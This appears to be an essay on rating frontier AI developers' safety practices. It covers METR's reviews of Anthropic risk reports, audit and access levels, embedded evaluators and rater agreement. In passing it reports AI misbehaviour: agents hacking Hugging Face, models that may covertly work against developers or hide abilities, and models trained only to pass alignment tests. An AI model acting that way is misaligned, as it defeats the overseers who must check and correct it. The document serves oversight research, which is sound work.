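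METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is a stronger warning. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training, which aims to give a model the goals its developer intends, contributed less to their judgement. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

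The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A deeper review might have been either more or less favourable.

Anthropic's process looks mature on paper. Its risk report runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report presents its case on misalignment as a series of numbered claims, and it has sections on limitations and on what changed since the previous report. An assessor grading risk reports on something like the documentation ladder would probably rate this one well on the first three levels.

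The numbered claims show why that would not settle the matter. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, that they could not do much harm unnoticed). Later claims are that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave. If METR is right, the first kind of claim provides most of the support for the conclusion, but a model's weakness is not evidence that the developer's process is good.

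If Anthropic's methods would find a low risk whether the risk was low or high, its report alone should hardly change anyone's mind. The methods would be as uninformative as the test that flags 10% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. METR's doubts are a milder version of this concern. A level for evaluation would therefore be more useful if it came with a short statement of what the safety case depends on. For example, a reader who saw "Level 3; safe mainly because the model is weak" would know that the case could fail at the next release.

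### The same process against a stronger model

Models have been improving quickly enough that tests can become too easy to measure their limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, before its release, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. The model completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's tests, and METR could not establish a limit without writing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also depended on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

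In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic had the same difficulty. By August, its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. An assessor would have seen the same protocol, staff and care as before.

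Even a test that does not saturate offers less protection as more models become dangerous. The earlier test caught 90% of dangerous models, and 1.2% of the models it cleared were dangerous. If 500 out of 1,000 models in the next generation are dangerous instead of 100, the same test will clear 50 dangerous models and 450 harmless ones. The dangerous share of cleared models will then be 10%, about eight times what it was. To get back to 1.2%, the developer would need a test that misses one dangerous model in 90 instead of one in ten.

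A regulator that requires level 3 from everyone would therefore be asking for less protection every year. It could instead raise the required level with the danger, much as COBIT's designers expected a company's target to depend on how heavily it relied on technology. For evaluation, the requirements might look like this:

| Situation | Minimum level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is well behind others that people have used widely without serious harm | 2 | Experience with stronger models provides most of the reassurance |
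| The model is near the frontier, and tests put it far below the danger threshold | 3 | The margin has to mean the same thing at every release |
| Tests no longer show a clear margin | 4 | The decision depends on how often the tests are wrong |
| The model has crossed the threshold | 5, plus evidence that the safeguards work | The safety case can no longer depend on the model's weakness |

This is circular because the developer's own tests determine which row applies. A company with poor tests might conclude that its model is far below the threshold and that it can keep using those tests. Part of the trigger should be something the developer can't easily underestimate, such as the computing power used in training or the model's results on public tests. If a test is saturated, the model should be treated as having no clear margin below the threshold.

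The threshold may also be in dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covers. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. If the required level depends on a threshold the company sets, the company can lower the requirement by moving the threshold. A company that needs a year to get from level 3 to level 4 also has to start before its models reach the third row.

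### Levels can fall

A company's practice can deteriorate without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company discovered it, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* connects the disclosure with a worse risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. An assessor who visits once a year could come just before such a gap opens and just after it closes, and record the same level both times.

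Companies also lower their standards on purpose. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The institute's panel described this as moving the goalposts and thought it had undermined safety frameworks generally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. That is more reason to question how harshly the panel judged the changes than to doubt that the companies made them.

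The companies' main reason is competition. If one developer stops and less careful ones continue, the careful developer loses its influence and the world may be no safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that the company can raise industry standards much more effectively while at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange in which critic Nathan Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

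Flexibility is a good argument for revising a test or threshold that proved to be badly chosen. It is a weaker argument for loosening a promise to stop, because such a promise is meant to hold even when it is hard to keep. The argument from competition is more serious, but if every company waits for the others, nobody stops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a joint pause, provided that several well-resourced companies in different countries stop at the same time, on terms everyone can verify. The institute observes that no company has committed to going first.

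Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

A maturity level might not reflect any of this. A company's level on the evaluation ladder depends on whether staff run, standardise and measure the tests, so the company could drop its promise to act on the results and stay at the same level. Something similar happened in the institute's own ratings. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose by one step in the same edition in which the institute criticised the company for weakening its pledge, presumably because other parts of the framework had improved.

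One remedy is to cap a company at level 2, however good its tests are, unless it says in advance what test result would stop a release. Promises that depend on competitors are harder to grade. An assessor could accept one if the company names the competitors and the conduct that would free it from the promise, because outsiders could then tell whether the condition had been met. The assessor should also list every requirement the company has removed since the last assessment, so that readers can distinguish a company that has always been at level 3 from one that was higher and is declining.

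### What companies do once the grade matters

Once customers or regulators care about a level, companies will look for the easiest way to reach it. Software developers made this complaint about the CMM, and the ladders for AI can be gamed in similar ways. At level 2, company C had 27 of its 30 planned owners and resources in place. If it had planned only those 27, it would have scored 100% with the same staff. At level 4 of the documentation ladder, a company can reduce its error rate by publishing fewer claims that anyone could check. At level 5, it can focus its search on the failures that are easiest to fix.

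A company can game a safety assessment without bad intentions. Companies report results on tests of whether their models have acceptable goals, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. A company could make its process more rigorous, see its scores improve and sincerely but wrongly believe that its models had become safer.

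An assessor can make the assessment harder to game by waiting until the company has finished its documents before choosing which releases and claims to examine. The assessor can also compare the company's plans with those for earlier models. For example, a company that needed 30 resources last year should have to explain why it needs 27 now.

The effect on candour may be more damaging, because outsiders depend on companies to report failures that nobody else can see. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing things it did not have to. The August report disclosed, among other things, that the company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run and that, in one case, nobody had monitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures are useful to other developers, who may have made the same mistakes, but they are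 also easy to quote against Anthropic.

Suppose two developers each have ten serious lapses in a year. One searches carefully, finds eight and publishes them, while the other hardly looks and finds one. Any ranking that counts known lapses will favour the second developer, and the first may decide to search less carefully next year. A better scale would grade how a developer searches for lapses, and would lower its level for a lapse it reported only if it then did nothing about it. A lapse that outsiders discover first is different, since it suggests that the developer's own checks don't work.

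Some evidence suggests that ratings can encourage openness. The Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies showed little interest in its survey at first but more than half answered the latest one, and that the survey already affects internal discussions. Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying so, and answering a questionnaire is easier for a company than admitting a failure. Mistral, which did not answer, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models like its own, whose users can add the safety controls they need. A company that thinks a scale is unfair has little reason to give its assessors more material.

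### Why the process is still worth grading

Developers could be graded on outcomes instead of processes, but there are very few catastrophes to measure. If a developer releases 30 models and none causes a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per release is about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the releases are similar, but newer models are more capable than older ones. A 10% risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable, so a clean record offers little reassurance at this stage.

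A clean record may also be partly luck. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says luck may be part of why Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Benton says competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. If that is right, the order in which companies have their worst incidents may reveal little about which is most careful.

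Near misses are more common than catastrophes and could serve as an intermediate measure, as the four Claude incidents do. An assessor could count how many the company found, how long each went unnoticed and whether the same cause produced another. The numbers would still depend on how hard the company looked. Cotra considers the science of how people might lose control of AI systems too young to have settled methods of measurement. Cotra also worries that talk of auditing companies is premature when they don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could check. A maturity scale could at least push companies to make such claims, but an assessor should be slow to award a high level for tests whose meaning experts still dispute.

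A low level is easier to interpret than a high one. If a developer tests only some of its models, or can't say who ran a test and how, its assurance that a model is harmless is weak evidence, though the model may still be harmless. A regulator that sees a low level can ask for better tests or look for evidence from outside the company before accepting the developer's word. If the level is high, the regulator can rule out some common mistakes and focus on the harder question of whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model.

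## Who can assign a level, and on what evidence?

Most of the evidence for a maturity level is inside the company, some of it only in employees' memories. An outsider with only public documents can grade a developer's documentation fairly well, but can't establish a level much above 1 for its evaluation practices. To assign a higher level, an assessor needs the company's cooperation, and readers need to know how much the assessor saw and on what terms.

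### What public documents can support

| Evaluation level | What public documents can show | What an assessor would still have to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Performed | The company reported a test and a result for each risk | Whether the person deciding on the release had the results beforehand |
| 2, Managed | A policy makes someone responsible | Whether that person had enough staff, time and computing power |
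| 3, Standardised | System cards describe similar methods at each release | The protocol and any departures from it |
| 4, Measured | Some margins of error or comparisons with outside teams | All the repeated runs, including any the company left out |
| 5, Improved | The company announced a correction | Whether the failure became rarer |

If three system cards in a row describe the same method, staff may have followed a protocol each time, or someone may have copied the paragraph from the previous card. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives exact test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

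An outsider grading documentation can check what the cards contain and when they came out, but not who reviewed them or how accurate they are.

A published statement can also be accurate but leave out relevant information the company has. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August 2026. In its published risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The unpublished version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR, working from the private report, calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An assessor checking the public statement against the records would have had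 to mark it as correct.

### "No evidence found" and "not done"

Suppose half of all developers plant faulty tasks to test their reviewers, and 30% of those that do mention it publicly. An assessor finds no mention of it in one developer's documents. Out of 100 developers, 50 don't do it and 35 do it without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention lowers the chance that this developer does it only from 50% to about 41% (35 ÷ 85).

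Now suppose the assessor can search the company's internal records and would find traces of the practice 95% of the time if it existed. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that the practice exists from 50% to about 5%. "No evidence found" comes close to meaning "not done" only in this second case.

A rating that gives zero both for practices a company doesn't follow and for practices it doesn't disclose is largely a transparency grade. Suppose company J follows nine out of ten required practices but publishes evidence of only four, while company K follows five and admits that it doesn't follow the others. If the assessor counts undisclosed practices as failures, J gets 40% and K gets 50%, although J does much more. K's openness deserves credit, but in a separate grade. Leaving out the unknown practices would be no better, because J would then get four out of four and companies would learn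 to publish only their strengths.

The assessor can avoid both problems by reporting that J follows between four and ten of the practices and K follows five. Recording why something is unknown also helps. If the assessor never asked, readers can't infer anything about the company from the gap. If the company refused to answer, readers may reasonably be suspicious. If the assessor had full access and a record that should exist was missing, the practice probably didn't take place, or at least not in a way anyone could rely on.

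### Four kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Likely bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff grading their own work | Almost everything, including what nobody wrote down | None | Too generous, especially if the grade will be public |
| Internal audit | Almost everything, on request | Independent of the team under review but not of the company | Reluctance to embarrass executives or delay a launch |
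| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to share | Depends on funding, contract terms and personal ties | Reluctance to lose access |
| Full audit | Deep access to the whole organisation | Protected by rules on payment and conflicts of interest | Reluctance to lose a client, if the company pays |

Self-assessment takes little effort and can be informative. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed several outside organisations that had tested its models, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. OpenAI said they had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. These organisations could contradict this if it were false. But OpenAI also said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and the company decides what is relevant.

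Internal auditors are employees who check other departments' work and normally report to the board, not to the managers they check. They can read budgets that outsiders would have to negotiate to see, and they can return every month. They are well placed to check levels 2 and 3, which mostly concern resources and whether staff follow the protocol. Level 4 is harder for them because few auditors know how to elicit a model's full abilities, and the colleagues who do may have designed the tests under review.

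At first, outside evaluators mainly tested models. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early versions since GPT-4, and lets the outside teams use their own methods. METR has also examined companies' internal evidence. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 report, also drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

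METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers whole companies. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and explained how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of at each release. This suits a maturity grade, which also covers a company's work over a period. The participants decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

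Brundage and colleagues want a full audit to go further, with auditors verifying a developer's claims and also comparing its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would look at the whole organisation, since a model can do harm without being released and a test of one component can mislead about the rest. They would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming results on tests the company selected.

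Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors protect their independence by disclosing financial relationships and waiting for a set period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors" could revoke the accreditation of those who do poor work. These safeguards matter most when the risk is high, because a company then has the most to gain from a lenient auditor.

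### Grading the check separately from the practice

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice as of January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
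- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information. They rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 continues in the same direction. Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- AAL-4 is the highest level, at which auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions.

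Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally, and call for research and pilot projects to change this.

An assurance level applies to the audit, not to the company's practices. Auditors could establish at AAL-2 that a developer's testing is chaotic, and a developer with excellent testing might never have been audited.

Suppose an AAL-1 audit puts company J's evaluation process at maturity level 4, relying largely on error counts that J supplied. An AAL-2 audit puts company K's at level 3 after tracing its test records. If someone adds each company's assurance level to its maturity level, both get 5. But J's next step should be a more thorough audit, while K should start measuring its errors.

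The next year, J has an AAL-2 audit. The auditors discover that its error counts left out most of the failed runs, so they put it at level 3. Its total is still 5, even though its maturity level has fallen and readers have better reason to believe the rating. Reporting "level 4, AAL-1" and then "level 3, AAL-2" would make the change clear and let readers see that J may have been at level 3 all along.

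The result should also have a date and conditions. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For instance, a level for evaluation might lapse if the developer replaced its testing team. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as governance at fixed intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for things that change daily.

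### What an evaluator can see of the model

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three Access Levels to make the requirement more concrete.

| Access Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can check | Suitable for |
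| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends requests and reads the outputs | Minimal | Whether basic outside tests reveal dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | Whether more targeted tests bring out abilities or weaknesses that basic ones missed | Significant jumps in capability |
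| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator has full access to the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | Whether further training reveals hidden abilities, and whether the company's own claims hold up | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Even black-box access can be quite informative if the company provides a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who have to wait for the public version face safeguards that hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave them with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result.

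Evaluators also need enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest evaluations take more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix those that don't work and rerun them.

Deeper access also carries risks. An evaluator could leak information about safeguards, work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, or take know-how from one company to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated contact person.

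An evaluator needs more than access to the model to assign a maturity grade. An evaluator with AL3 access might show that a developer's tests missed a dangerous ability, which matters a great deal for level 4, but might not know whether the testing team had enough staff or skipped part of the protocol before a launch.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, the risk may depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. Apollo also argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

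### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can publicly describe the redactions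 and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, but it discloses that AI companies give it access to models and free usage.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the announcement, when Anthropic had only promised the access. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points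 out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

The objection about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't turn its examiners away. The social ties have not stopped METR from bluntly criticising Anthropic's risk report, but they could still affect which questions METR's staff think to ask.

The redactions have already limited what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.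 But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months.
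- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

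Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their unedited reasoning, along with selected evaluations and many transcripts from past runs. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

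Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Any assessor who assigns a maturity level could do the same.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Suppose an engineer mentioned that the team drops part of its protocol when a launch is close. A maturity assessor would want that information for level 3, and it may not appear in any record. If Apollo couldn't establish it independently, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

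OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary agreement to the pilot.

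None of these teams assigns maturity levels. METR's access at Anthropic probably comes closest to what levels 2 and 3 would require, while Transluce's review of how well OpenAI's evaluations work is nearer to level 4. An assessor with only six weeks couldn't watch a protocol in use across several releases and would have to rely on old records.

### Would another assessor give the same level?

The usual way to find out is to have two assessors rate the same processes without seeing each other's ratings. Suppose they each grade 20 processes and use only levels 1 to 3:

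| | Second assessor: level 1 | Second assessor: level 2 | Second assessor: level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First assessor: level 1** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **First assessor: level 2** | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| **First assessor: level 3** | 0 | 1 | 4 |

They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. But they would agree on some processes by luck, and a disagreement of two levels is worse than a disagreement of one. Weighted kappa takes both into account:

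weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the assessors ÷ average gap expected by chance)

The assessors differ by one level on four of the 20 processes, so the average gap is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 levels. Each assessor gave level 1 five times, level 2 ten times and level 3 five times. If they had assigned those levels at random, the average gap would be 0.75. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

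If the four disagreements had all been between levels 1 and 3, with the same totals for each level, the assessors would still have agreed on 80% of the processes. But the average gap would have been 0.4 levels, and weighted kappa would have fallen to about 0.47.

This calculation treats every step between levels as equally large, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. Some researchers square the gaps so that large disagreements count for more, which would make the two results 0.80 and 0.20. Anyone who reports a kappa should therefore state the weights.

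Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every process is at the same level. Suppose two assessors rate 20 processes and both put the same 18 at level 2. Of the other two, each assessor puts a different one at level 3 and the other at level 2. They agree on 90% of the processes, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because two assessors who gave level 2 almost every time would agree that often by chance. This could easily happen with only a handful of frontier developers. Publishing the table of ratings next to the kappa lets readers see why it is low.

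For yes-or-no indicators, the same approach compares how often scorers agree with how often they would agree by chance. The two researchers who scored companies' White House commitments agreed about 76% of the time, against roughly 50% by chance. Their kappa was therefore about (0.76 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.52, which is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Two assessors can agree and both be wrong, especially if they read the same misleading system card. Their agreement is stronger evidence if each decides separately which records to request and whom to interview. They should compare individual ratings as well as final levels, because a cumulative rule can turn one small disagreement into a difference of several levels, or hide a disagreement completely.

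When two assessors assign different levels, the reasons for the difference are more useful than the levels themselves. One assessor may have found a record that the other missed, or they may have read a requirement differently, in which case someone should rewrite it. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence and reasoning as they can, so that outsiders can judge the assessors too. This would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly assessor. METR's report on the attack included an appendix on its methods, but not the prompts or code METR used.

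Redactions limit how far outsiders can repeat an assessment. If a company hides most of the important evidence, the second assessor also needs inside access, and should preferably come from a different organisation. OpenAI now has four outside teams, but each is studying a different subject, so readers will learn little from their reports about whether the teams would have given the same process the same grade.
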